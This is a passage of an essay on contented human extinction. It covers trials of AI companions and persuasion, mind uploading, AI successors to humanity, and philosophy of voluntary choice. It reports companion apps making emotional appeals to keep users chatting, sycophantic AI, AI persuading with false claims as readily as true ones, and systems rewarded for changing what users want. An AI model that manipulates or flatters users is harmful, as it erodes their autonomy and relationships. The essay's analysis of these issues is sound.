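In another large trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. However, participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have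 led to heavier use rather than the reverse. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. People talked for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, which is barely more than the study required and hardly suggests compulsive use.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either using the companion app Replika or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 183-person trial of the same design, apparently the same one. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. With so few people, the trial could have missed a small effect, but it counts against the idea that companions quickly captivate almost anyone.

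A taste for AI could also make people less satisfied with each other. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied AI that tends to agree with users and affirm their views. After three weeks, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their interactions with other people. When given a choice, most people preferred this style because it made them feel understood rather than because the advice was better. This fits the accounts of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees who came to expect more of partners than any person could give. This effect also threatens family life more directly than a new hobby would, because it makes human relationships less appealing.

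Such habits may be reversible. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues ended, people who had given up AI for two weeks were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others, and said they were using AI less. But usage records from those who shared them showed no clear difference, so people may have changed how they thought about AI more than how much they used it.

Social disapproval may also slow the spread of a taste for AI companions. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees lied about using AI because many of his artist friends were strongly against it, and another said the worst part of the relationship was being unable to tell anyone. This disapproval would probably weaken if AI companions became common.

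### Persuasion and how long it lasts

An argument can change someone's mind in minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy before and after talking to a human or an AI that argued for it. They were not told which they were talking to.

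Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes, moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Training the debaters against the AI did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

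AI could also change what people did. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of this influence faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving, made roughly four and a half months after the first.

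A single conversation is therefore unlikely to permanently put someone off having children. An AI companion could return to the subject every day for years, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated persuasion. Changing one's mind about a policy or giving away a few pence also has little effect on a person's life, whereas the decision to have children affects much of it.

A government or church that wanted more births could also use AI to persuade people to have children, as could grandparents hoping for grandchildren. AI could push nearly everyone towards childlessness only if a few companies or governments controlled most of the systems people talk to, or if many systems shared the same bias. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could decide which positions their models will argue for, so concentrated control is possible.

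### Designing for attachment or against it

Companion apps have several features that could deepen attachment. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes how Replika can use augmented reality to make a companion appear to be in the user's room. Kindroid lets people create several characters to form a circle of support. After more than fifty exchanges, companions on Nika AI write a journal entry about the conversation and how they supposedly felt about it. The paper also cites Muldoon and Parke's work on how companion platforms use glamorous language and highly sexualised avatars to make chatbots more attractive.

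Companion apps can also make it harder for users to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that in a study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before they stopped chatting, which gives an app a chance to respond. Some apps replied with emotional appeals like those people use in relationships. Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, showed no sign of this, so a companion app can work without such appeals.

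It is less clear which features increase attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model a memory of earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. Warmth is still a concern, because the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the neutral version to the moderately warm one. A more lifelike chatbot does not always create a stronger bond. Fang and colleagues found that people who typed to ChatGPT became more dependent on it than people who spoke to it for the same amount of time.

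AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to human goals. It usually treats those goals as fixed in advance and independent of the AI. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) rejects this assumption and proposes "socioaffective" alignment, which would take account of how an AI and its user's social and psychological life affect each other. Under this approach, a user's growing demand for an AI's company would not be enough to show that the AI was serving the user well.

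Developers could train models on how people rate them after several weeks rather than after a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues' finding that first impressions exaggerated how much people would go on enjoying the warm versions supports this approach. But by then the AI has already influenced the people giving the ratings, so developers would still have to choose, as in Carroll's model, between what people wanted at the start and what they have come to want.

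### The wish for children

None of these trials reports an effect on whether people want children, and no experiment seems to have tested for one. The longest exposure to a chatbot was four weeks, far too short to show how someone's hopes for a family develop between the ages of 20 and 40. Kirk and colleagues found a greater desire for AI companionship, but a person can want both an AI companion and a family.

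A good test would measure how many children people want at three points: before they start using an AI companion, after years of use, and after they stop. Researchers would also need to separate people who no longer wanted children from those who still did but had not found a partner, because only the first group's desires would have changed. The answers people gave after stopping would show whether the new desire had become their own or depended on continued use. If it faded within months, as most of the persuasive effects did, the system would have to keep influencing people throughout their childbearing years.

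## If people upload their minds, has humanity ended?

Uploading could end births without weakening anyone's wish for children, because a person who has left their body for a computer can no longer have a child in the ordinary way. People might accept this gladly if they expected to live for thousands of years. Whether humanity would then end with the last biological death depends on what "humanity" means and on whether the uploads are conscious and are still the same people.

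### How uploading would work

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers describes three main methods. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place, until nothing biological remains. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner reads the living brain in enough detail to copy it without harming the person.

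All three methods are a long way off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains. Researchers have mapped the wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, but nobody has recorded every firing of more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron, for a small worm, to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in one human brain would cost more than $8 trillion.

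Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which produces the same behaviour as a brain through the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only needs to match the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably invent a memory. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not. Companies could sell imitations trained on diaries long before anyone could emulate a human brain, but the philosophical argument that a person could survive as an upload applies only to emulations.

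### Would an upload be conscious?

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, for example when it sees red or feels pain. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect each other, whatever they are made of, so a good enough silicon copy of a brain would be conscious. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious.

Chalmers favours functionalism, and his main argument for it uses gradual uploading, in which devices replace a person's neurons one at a time. If each device responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, the person behaves as before and says that nothing has changed. Consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade or remain. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or some even smaller part, would have to switch it off. If it faded, the person might at some stage see only in black and white but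 sincerely insist that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers doubts that a conscious being could be this wrong about its own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would remain.

This argument is suggestive but not a proof. It assumes that a device can duplicate everything that matters about a neuron. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can also accept that experience would fade as devices replaced neurons. Reports from the person whose neurons were replaced would be poor evidence either way, because the devices would produce the same reports with or without experience.

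*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) says that biological theories of consciousness have recently gained support, partly because AI systems can now seem human in conversation without being conscious. This is a weaker reason to doubt that uploads are conscious than to doubt that chatbots are, since an emulation copies how a brain works and not just what people say. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects more generally that consciousness is closely tied to regulating a fragile body that has to keep itself alive (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), and an emulated brain might have no such body. But *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) notes that Seth's objection is to digital computers, and that he leaves open whether artificial systems that work continuously, rather than in discrete steps, could be conscious.

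Functionalists can reply that engineers could also emulate the body and its surroundings, as *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) suggests. Yet the paper also allows that two systems could behave and describe themselves alike but differ in experience, if their internal structures differed in the right way. So even a functionalist has reason to check how an upload works before believing what it says.

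In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts whether a computer system could ever have experiences. The median answer was a 90 per cent chance that this is possible in principle, and the experts thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to have experiences. The sample probably overrepresents people who already took the idea seriously. The estimate is also only for possibility in principle, so the chance that a particular method of uploading would work must be lower.

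### Would the upload be the same person?

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the one who was uploaded. If a woman had a twin who matched her molecule for molecule, the twin would have experiences just like hers, but having a twin would not let the woman survive her own death.

Chalmers imagines that a scanner copies a man called Dave without harming him. The biological man, BioDave, goes home to his friends and possessions, while DigiDave wakes up in a computer. BioDave seems to be Dave, and DigiDave only a copy. If DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave. This suggests that destructive uploading kills people.

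Gradual uploading suggests that a person could survive being uploaded. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's original brain with artificial parts each month, and let Daveₙ be the person after *n* months. Replacing 1 per cent of a brain doesn't seem to make anyone a different person, so Daveₙ₊₁ = Daveₙ at every step. If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*, so Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is still Dave. The surgeons could do the same work in hours, minutes or seconds, and it is unclear why doing it all at once would be different.

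These arguments cannot both be right about destructive uploading. An optimist can say that a copied person splits in two and survives, in the sense that matters, as both. A pessimist can say that a person moves from one brain to the other only through gradual steps, so an instant replacement leaves them behind. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate to try the destructive kind. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In that survey, 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death.

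The philosopher Susan Schneider is more pessimistic. She told the journalist John Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that the hero of the television comedy *Upload* dies on the scanning table and leaves at best a "digital doppelganger", which may or may not be conscious. In Nautilus, she called uploading "suicide". She does not think gradual replacement is safe either, because if the self depends on a working brain, replacing too much of the brain will kill the person. She would have to explain which replacement would be fatal, or how survival could be a matter of degree.

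### What "humanity" means

In the simplest sense, humanity is the species *Homo sapiens*, which ends when its last member dies. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns gives several cases in which this definition seems inadequate. In one, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. The species survives, but there is no more science, art or complex language, and many people would say that humanity had ended.

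Humanity could also mean intelligent beings descended from us, whatever kind of body they have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent that we create. Uploads could belong to humanity in this sense, and so could AI systems that were never human.

Or humanity could be something distinct from its members, as a forest is distinct from its trees. Finneron-Burns discusses an example from Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch, without knowing that earlier ones existed. People still exist, but they no longer share a history. On this view, humanity is a shared enterprise that outlasts its participants, and uploads could continue it if they preserved its knowledge and culture.

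Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity ends if uploads replace us, even if they can do everything we can, and she thinks this would be no better than ordinary extinction. To explain why bodies matter, she draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. It may not matter from the universe's point of view who makes scientific discoveries, but we feel a kinship with our own kind. Kinship is a more convincing reason to object to being replaced by newly designed machines than by uploads. A woman whose uploaded father remembered her childhood might well feel that he was still her kin.

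### Four possible outcomes

If everyone has uploaded and the last biological human has died, the species is extinct. Humanity has then ended by Finneron-Burns's definition, whatever the uploads are like. The answer varies more under the other meanings.

| The uploads are | Has the line of descendants ended? | Has the shared enterprise ended? | Was people's contentment mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
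| The same people, conscious and creating new minds | No | No | No |
| The same people, conscious but creating no new minds | Not while they last | Not while they last | No |
| Conscious copies of people who died | No | Probably not | Yes, if they expected to survive |
| Not conscious | Yes, unless intelligence without experience counts | Yes, unless it can go on without experience | Yes |

If the same people survive uploading and create new minds, the change is more like a migration than an extinction. They would be right to expect that they would live on and that others would follow them. Some people might still mourn the loss of human bodies, but others could be content with uploading without being mistaken about what happened.

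If uploaded people survive but create no new minds, they are a last generation that does not age. They could still die out slowly. If accidents destroyed one upload in 10,000 each year, a population of 8 billion would halve about every 7,000 years and disappear after roughly 230,000. Unlike a biological last generation, they would have no childbearing years to run out, so they could decide to create new minds as long as any of them survived. A failure that destroyed all the computers at once would be more dangerous than these gradual losses.

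If the uploads are conscious copies and the originals died, humanity may continue even though everyone who uploaded is dead. The copies remember choosing to upload and wrongly believe that they survived it. Some people may not have expected to survive. A dying woman, for example, might know that she would not wake up and still be glad to leave a copy, as a parent is glad to leave a child. But if healthy people underwent destructive uploading because they expected to survive, the process killed them. That would be a fatal accident on a vast scale rather than a contented extinction, which by definition involves no killing. The case would fit the definition better if people lived out their biological lives and had no children because they expected to continue as uploads afterwards.

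If the uploads are not conscious, they only act content, and nobody is left who actually is. The people who uploaded were content beforehand only because they were wrong about what would follow. Under Bostrom's definition, taken literally, the uploads might still count as humanity, since it requires intelligence and does not mention experience. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) argues that if extinction threatened, we should create artificial "heirs" that are at least conscious or rational, and that preserving human knowledge and skills would be worthwhile even if the heirs felt nothing. Anyone who thinks value depends on experience would see no value in heirs that feel nothing, whatever knowledge they preserved.

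### Successors that were never human

Some writers think that AI systems could take humanity's place even if no person survived in them. Personal identity is then no longer at issue, but whether the systems are conscious still is. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* opens with a passage from roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec insists that this future is "not oblivion". Dietrich's *After The Humans Are Gone* goes further and argues that building intelligent machines and then bringing about our own extinction is the best thing that could happen to us.

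The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives a more careful argument that once we can create designed minds, we should let them replace us. He starts from the widely held view that it is wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves, even when our choice affects which people will exist. He sees no good reason to treat benefits differently, so he thinks we should also make future lives much better when this requires little sacrifice from us. Designed minds could avoid ageing, cruelty and desires they could never satisfy, and might need fewer resources than human bodies.

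He does not want anyone to be forced, killed, or banned from having children. Humanity could undergo a "gradual petering out", with each generation much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. This is close to a contented extinction, except that people would be acting on a philosopher's argument rather than on preferences shaped by AI.

Even if Shiller is right about the designed minds, his argument supports a much smaller human population better than it supports extinction. He allows that we could keep a token number of people for diversity, and a few thousand would use almost none of the resources he wants to save. He also assumes, without arguing for it, that we could make artificial minds conscious, though he grants that it is reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know we had succeeded.

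In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines what would follow if this assumption were false. A society could have wonderful technology and structures more intricate than anything on Earth today, but no one in it who is conscious or whose welfare matters. He calls this a "Disneyland with no children". His point is that a successor civilisation could flourish by every outward measure without benefiting anyone. He is not defending the human species for its own sake, since he thinks it might be very desirable for us to turn into something else.

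Such a society could also develop from one whose members were conscious at first. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of the book, explains that artificial minds competing for wages might lose consciousness if being conscious did not help them earn more. Uploads could make the same change to themselves gradually, through edits meant to make them more efficient.

### Why it is riskier if everyone uploads

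Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that uploads are not conscious. For one person, uploading is then as risky as an operation that kills one patient in ten. If 8 billion people had that operation, about 800 million would die and 7.2 billion would live. But if 8 billion people uploaded by the same method, there would be a 90 per cent chance that all the uploads were conscious and a 10 per cent chance that none were. The expected number of deaths is 800 million in both cases, but only mass uploading carries a 10 per cent risk of losing everyone, along with anyone who might have lived later.

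Surgeons can also stop operating if too many patients die, but a failed upload might leave no such evidence. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for later revival, one respondent observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, remain enthusiastic. A perfect emulation would be equally likely to say it was conscious whether or not it was. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, such reports would therefore leave the 10 per cent doubt unchanged, however many uploads made them.

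People would probably be reassured anyway. Chalmers expects that once friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced and are behaving normally, few people will seriously doubt that they are conscious. He admits it would still be logically possible that uploading turns everyone into zombies, beings that act like people but feel nothing. But he thinks this idea would come to seem like the suggestion that people of another ethnicity are zombies. If he is right about how people would react, doubts could disappear without any new evidence that uploads are conscious.

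Schneider is more hopeful that science can settle the question, and told Horgan that she had proposed two tests for consciousness in machines. But a perfect emulation would pass any test based only on what it says or does, whether or not it felt anything. A well-supported theory of consciousness could be more useful than such a test, because it might show which physical features matter. Researchers don't have one yet, and according to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, the disagreement between rival theories may be impossible to resolve.

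The simplest protection would be for some people to stay biological and keep having children. Estimates of the smallest population that could persist go up to 40,000 people, or one in every 200,000 people alive today. If researchers later discovered that uploads felt nothing, the remaining biological humans could rebuild. But each generation would have to choose children and a mortal life while everyone else appeared to have stopped dying.

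## Are such choices voluntary?

If nearly everyone uploaded their minds, a woman who stayed biological would grow old among friends who no longer aged. If she gave in and uploaded too, nobody would have forced her, but it isn't obvious that she would have chosen freely. The same doubt applies to a man who never looks for a partner because his AI companion is so agreeable, and to a couple who stop wanting children after a company adjusts their brain implants.

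A choice is voluntary if it belongs to the chooser in a way that lets others treat it as the chooser's own. Philosophers disagree about what this takes, and they have different purposes. Serena Olsaretti asks when it is fair to leave people with the bad consequences of their choices, and she looks at the alternatives they had. Harry Frankfurt and Alfred Mele ask when someone is morally responsible. Frankfurt looks at whether people want the desires they act on, and Mele at how they came by those desires. John Christman also looks at how people came by their desires, but he asks when a desire is autonomous, or truly a person's own. All these conditions are relevant to whether a last generation would really have chosen to be the last, even if we blame nobody for being childless.

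### Acceptable alternatives

Olsaretti, quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, holds that people act non-voluntarily when they do something because they have no acceptable alternative. By this definition, acceptability is objective, so someone who thinks champagne is the only drink worth having isn't forced to drink it.

*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) retells two of Olsaretti's examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She wants to leave, but stays because she would die on the way. She is free to leave because nobody is stopping her, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives happily in a city surrounded by a fence that no one can cross. She isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily, because the fence isn't her reason for staying.

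A person's reasons therefore matter as well as their options. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, gives the example of someone whose only alternative to a job is starvation, but who does it voluntarily if they would do it anyway. In a world where hardly anyone dates, a woman who would prefer her AI companion to any man is like Wendy. Her neighbour, who took a companion only because she could find no one and couldn't bear to be alone, may be like Daisy.

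Whether the neighbour is like Daisy depends on how bad being alone would be. Olsaretti's example of an unacceptable alternative is one that deprives a person of basic needs such as food, water or shelter. Colburn proposes that the harm must be more than someone could reasonably be expected to bear. Ordinary loneliness may fall short of that, though severe isolation might not.

Colburn also argues that an option doesn't become unacceptable just because another is far better. Choosing a delightful AI companion over dating would then be voluntary, even if dating looked irrational by comparison. Econlib's hostile review, *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, interprets Olsaretti as holding that an offer too good to refuse forces someone to accept it. On that reading, someone offered their dream job would be forced to take it, so Colburn's version is more plausible.

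False beliefs can also make a choice non-voluntary. In one of Colburn's examples, a robber points a gun at Hilda, a bank manager, who opens the safe because she thinks the gun is loaded. The gun is empty, so she could safely have refused, but she still acted non-voluntarily. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to Colburn, Olsaretti accepts this point but asks whether every kind of false belief should count. If an AI companion convinced a lonely man that no woman would ever love him, he might be in Hilda's position.

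The definition is less helpful when people are wrong about the option they choose. Suppose a healthy woman undergoes destructive uploading because she expects to survive, but it kills her. She had an acceptable alternative and knew it, so by Olsaretti's definition she acted voluntarily. But she chose to be uploaded, not to die, just as someone who unknowingly drinks poisoned wine chooses only to drink wine. A voluntary choice counts as consent to its result only if the person understands what they are choosing.

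Uploading to avoid death can be voluntary or non-voluntary, depending on whether the person could wait. Colburn considers a heavy drinker who gives up alcohol because it would eventually kill him. One more drink probably wouldn't kill him, so his decision to stop today is voluntary. By the same reasoning, a healthy thirty-year-old who uploads to escape old age does so voluntarily, because she could wait. A dying man who uploads because he has no other way to live does so non-voluntarily, like a patient who accepts life-saving surgery. This doesn't make his decision unwise, and he may be very glad to have the option.

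Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about choices made out of duty. Someone who sees a drowning baby and can easily save it has no morally acceptable alternative. Colburn thinks the rescue is still voluntary, because only alternatives that would seriously harm the chooser can make a choice non-voluntary. Olsaretti thinks the moral character of the options should count too. In Vinding's imaginary world, everyone thinks extinction is morally best. If having children there really were wrong, Olsaretti's view implies that people who stopped out of duty would act non-voluntarily, since they would have no acceptable alternative. If they were mistaken about the duty, they would act voluntarily, like the champagne drinker. It is odd that people would have to be wrong about ethics to choose voluntarily, which is a reason to prefer Colburn's view.

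### Wanting to have a desire

Frankfurt's theory concerns people's attitudes to their own desires. According to course notes from Pomona College, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to move one to act. A doctor who wants to feel a craving for drugs so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to act on it, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

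Frankfurt uses three drug addicts to show why this matters. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes he didn't act on his craving. The "wanton" addict takes it without considering whether he wants to act on his craving. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. Frankfurt denies that this addict's will is free, since he couldn't stop if he tried. But Frankfurt says he still takes the drug "freely and of his own free will" because he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

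AI could produce all three kinds of user. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees, who wished he had never needed his AI companion, was like the unwilling addict. A man who spends his thirties playing online games without asking whether he wants to live like that is like the wanton. He may end up childless without having approved or disapproved of the desires that led to it. A contented user who knows how attached she is and approves of it is like the willing addict, so Frankfurt would count her as acting freely.

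Frankfurt later added that people must be wholehearted about a desire and that it must fit well with the rest of their minds. If a person's desire does fit, he wrote, "it really does not matter how he got that way". On this view, contented extinction is almost automatically voluntary, because people who are wholeheartedly content with their lives endorse the desires they live by.

Cyr describes a popular objection to Frankfurt's theory, which is that manipulation could be the only reason someone meets its conditions. Suppose a brain implant removed a woman's wish for children and also made her approve of the removal. She would have the desires she wanted, but only because the implant's makers had supplied both the desires and the approval. Requiring her to approve of that approval wouldn't help, since they could supply that too. Frankfurt's theory can be used to identify people who are unhappy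 with their own desires, but not to distinguish engineered contentment from any other kind.

### Where the desire came from

Mele's best-known case, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, is meant to show that history matters. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she loves her subject. Beth is equally talented, but has decided after long reflection that other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of doing so just as strongly. When they sit down to work, their minds are alike in every way that matters to Frankfurt, but only Ann seems to be living by her own values.

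Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates a detailed condition for cases of this kind. A person isn't morally responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

1. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The person was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which the person didn't consent and for which they weren't responsible, suddenly and radically changed the values so that the action became attractive.
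4. After the change, the person either can't bring themselves to do otherwise, or could do so only because of other new values unlike the ones they lost.

Some engineered childlessness would meet this condition. A woman who had always been determined to have a family, and whose determination was the result of her own reflection, might wake up after a secret procedure with no wish for one. But the condition is narrow. It excludes many people who want children, because they have sometimes wanted a life without them. It also excludes someone whom an AI companion changed gradually over ten years, and someone who consented to the procedure by asking for it.

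These exceptions don't show that the choice is voluntary. Mele describes one way people can lose responsibility and doesn't claim it is the only one. He also recognises that some implanted attitudes make little difference to responsibility. In another of his examples, Phil regularly helps build houses for the poor, but believes for philosophical reasons that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night, brain surgery gives him the opposite belief, and the next morning he builds houses as usual but thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that most people would say Phil had stopped being responsible for his good deed. If an AI system merely made a committed bachelor feel prouder of being single, his choice to stay single would probably still be his own.

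An app's everyday influence may be closer to a third example of Mele's, which *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses. Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator gives him an urge to snack that he can easily resist. He gives in 5 per cent of the time, about nine times in all. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for these snacks depends on whether the urges arose normally or came from the manipulator.

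Small urges could still have a large effect over a lifetime. If an app tempted someone every evening for twenty years and succeeded 5 per cent of the time, it would take about 365 evenings. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) makes the general point that losing an hour to a website is trivial, but losing years to mindless scrolling is not. The person could be responsible for each evening without ever deciding to give up a year of evenings, or the relationships that might have begun then.

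Christman's condition is better suited to gradual change. Roughly, a desire is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after learning how they came to have it and reflecting carefully. Suppose a man learns that a company adjusted his AI companion's personality every week to keep him talking. The attachment is his own if he does not mind, but not if he feels that the company has used him and no longer recognises the attachment as part of who he is.

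This test is also weak because the man's reaction depends on the mind he has now, and a thorough enough manipulator could have made sure he wouldn't object. An app that affects only how someone spends their evenings leaves most of their mind unchanged, so their reaction is still informative. The reaction of someone whose values have all been engineered is much less informative. The man would also need to know what the company had done, and it might have commercial reasons not to tell him.

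### Control that feels like freedom

The brainwashers erased Beth's earlier values, but Robert Kane describes a kind of control that needn't erase anything, which he calls covert, non-constraining control. *Castle's Choice* explains it as getting people to do one's bidding through methods such as brainwashing or careful conditioning, without their knowing it or feeling coerced. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) note that Kane's example is *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a community that shapes its members' behaviour. The members can do whatever they want because their upbringing has taught them to want only what they can have. A generation that grew up with AI companions and never thought of having a family might feel just as free.

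Philosophers who think that freedom is incompatible with determinism use such cases in the manipulation argument. Determinism is the view that earlier events fix everything that happens, including what people want. These philosophers claim that victims of covert control aren't free, and that if determinism is true, everyone's desires result from causes they didn't choose, just as the victims' desires do. They conclude that if determinism is true, nobody is free. Murray and Lombrozo describe how Derk Pereboom reaches this conclusion through a series of cases, from direct manipulation to cultural indoctrination to ordinary determinism, and challenges his opponents to say where freedom begins.

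A defender of contented extinction can reply that nobody chooses their genes, parents or native culture. A woman who wants children because her grandmother praised motherhood didn't choose the source of that wish any more than her neighbour chose the software that made her want a companion. The defender can argue that if the first woman can choose voluntarily, so can the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) says that everything people do is a response to circumstances they don't control, but that only some influences undermine people's authority over their own actions.

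The difference may lie in what an influence does to a person's ability to think. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, autonomous people needn't be the ultimate source of their desires, but they must be able to assess them critically. Some philosophers add that they must be able to respond to a wide enough range of reasons. A grandmother's praise usually leaves a girl able to notice that motherhood can be exhausting and to decide against it, whereas a drug that stopped her from taking such facts seriously would remove that ability. Garnett's *Freedom and Indoctrination* proposes that a kind of freedom he calls social autonomy explains what is wrong with both ordinary indoctrination and stranger cases of manipulation. He is responding to the objection that if freedom is compatible with determinism, then people can also act freely and responsibly under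 some forms of radical manipulation.

Every wish has causes, so it isn't enough to object that AI caused someone's wish to be childless. A better objection is that AI left them less able to question the wish. Incompatibilists such as Pereboom can accept the comparison between the two women, but they would conclude that if determinism is true, neither is free in the sense incompatibilists care about. That would make the first woman's choice less voluntary than it seemed, but it gives no reason to think the second woman's is more voluntary.

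### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main proposals into influence that bypasses or undermines reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion. A popular version of the first defines manipulation as hidden influence, which fits subliminal advertising but not nagging or guilt trips, since these are usually obvious. Defining manipulation as trickery covers lies and flattery but also leaves out nagging. A workable definition is that manipulation changes what people do through trickery or non-coercive pressure rather than by helping them see good reasons. This doesn't explain what the two methods have in common, but it covers most familiar cases. For example, a companion app that pretended to be heartbroken whenever its user said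 goodbye would be using both trickery and pressure.

Manipulation in this sense doesn't always make a choice non-voluntary. Sarah Buss points out that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make their own choices, and that human courtship involves a lot of manipulation, much of it harmless or even valuable. An AI companion that flirts and flatters may do nothing that a human suitor wouldn't. But a suitor generally has one person to charm and can be hurt in turn. A company can test a thousand kinds of flattery on millions of people and keep whichever works best, so its users may find it harder to resist.

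It is unclear whether an app can manipulate anyone if nobody meant it to. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different notifications and page designs and keeps those that hold people's attention. It might end up with designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Carroll and colleagues showed that a system trained on people's reactions can be rewarded for changing what they want, even if its designers did not intend this.

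Some philosophers would say that this isn't manipulation because there is no intention behind it. Others would say that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that machines can manipulate only in a looser sense. In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously want that. Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need only want to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. Klenk goes further and defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which manipulators don't choose their methods for their potential to reveal reasons to people. An algorithm that selects notifications only by how long they keep people online fits this description well.

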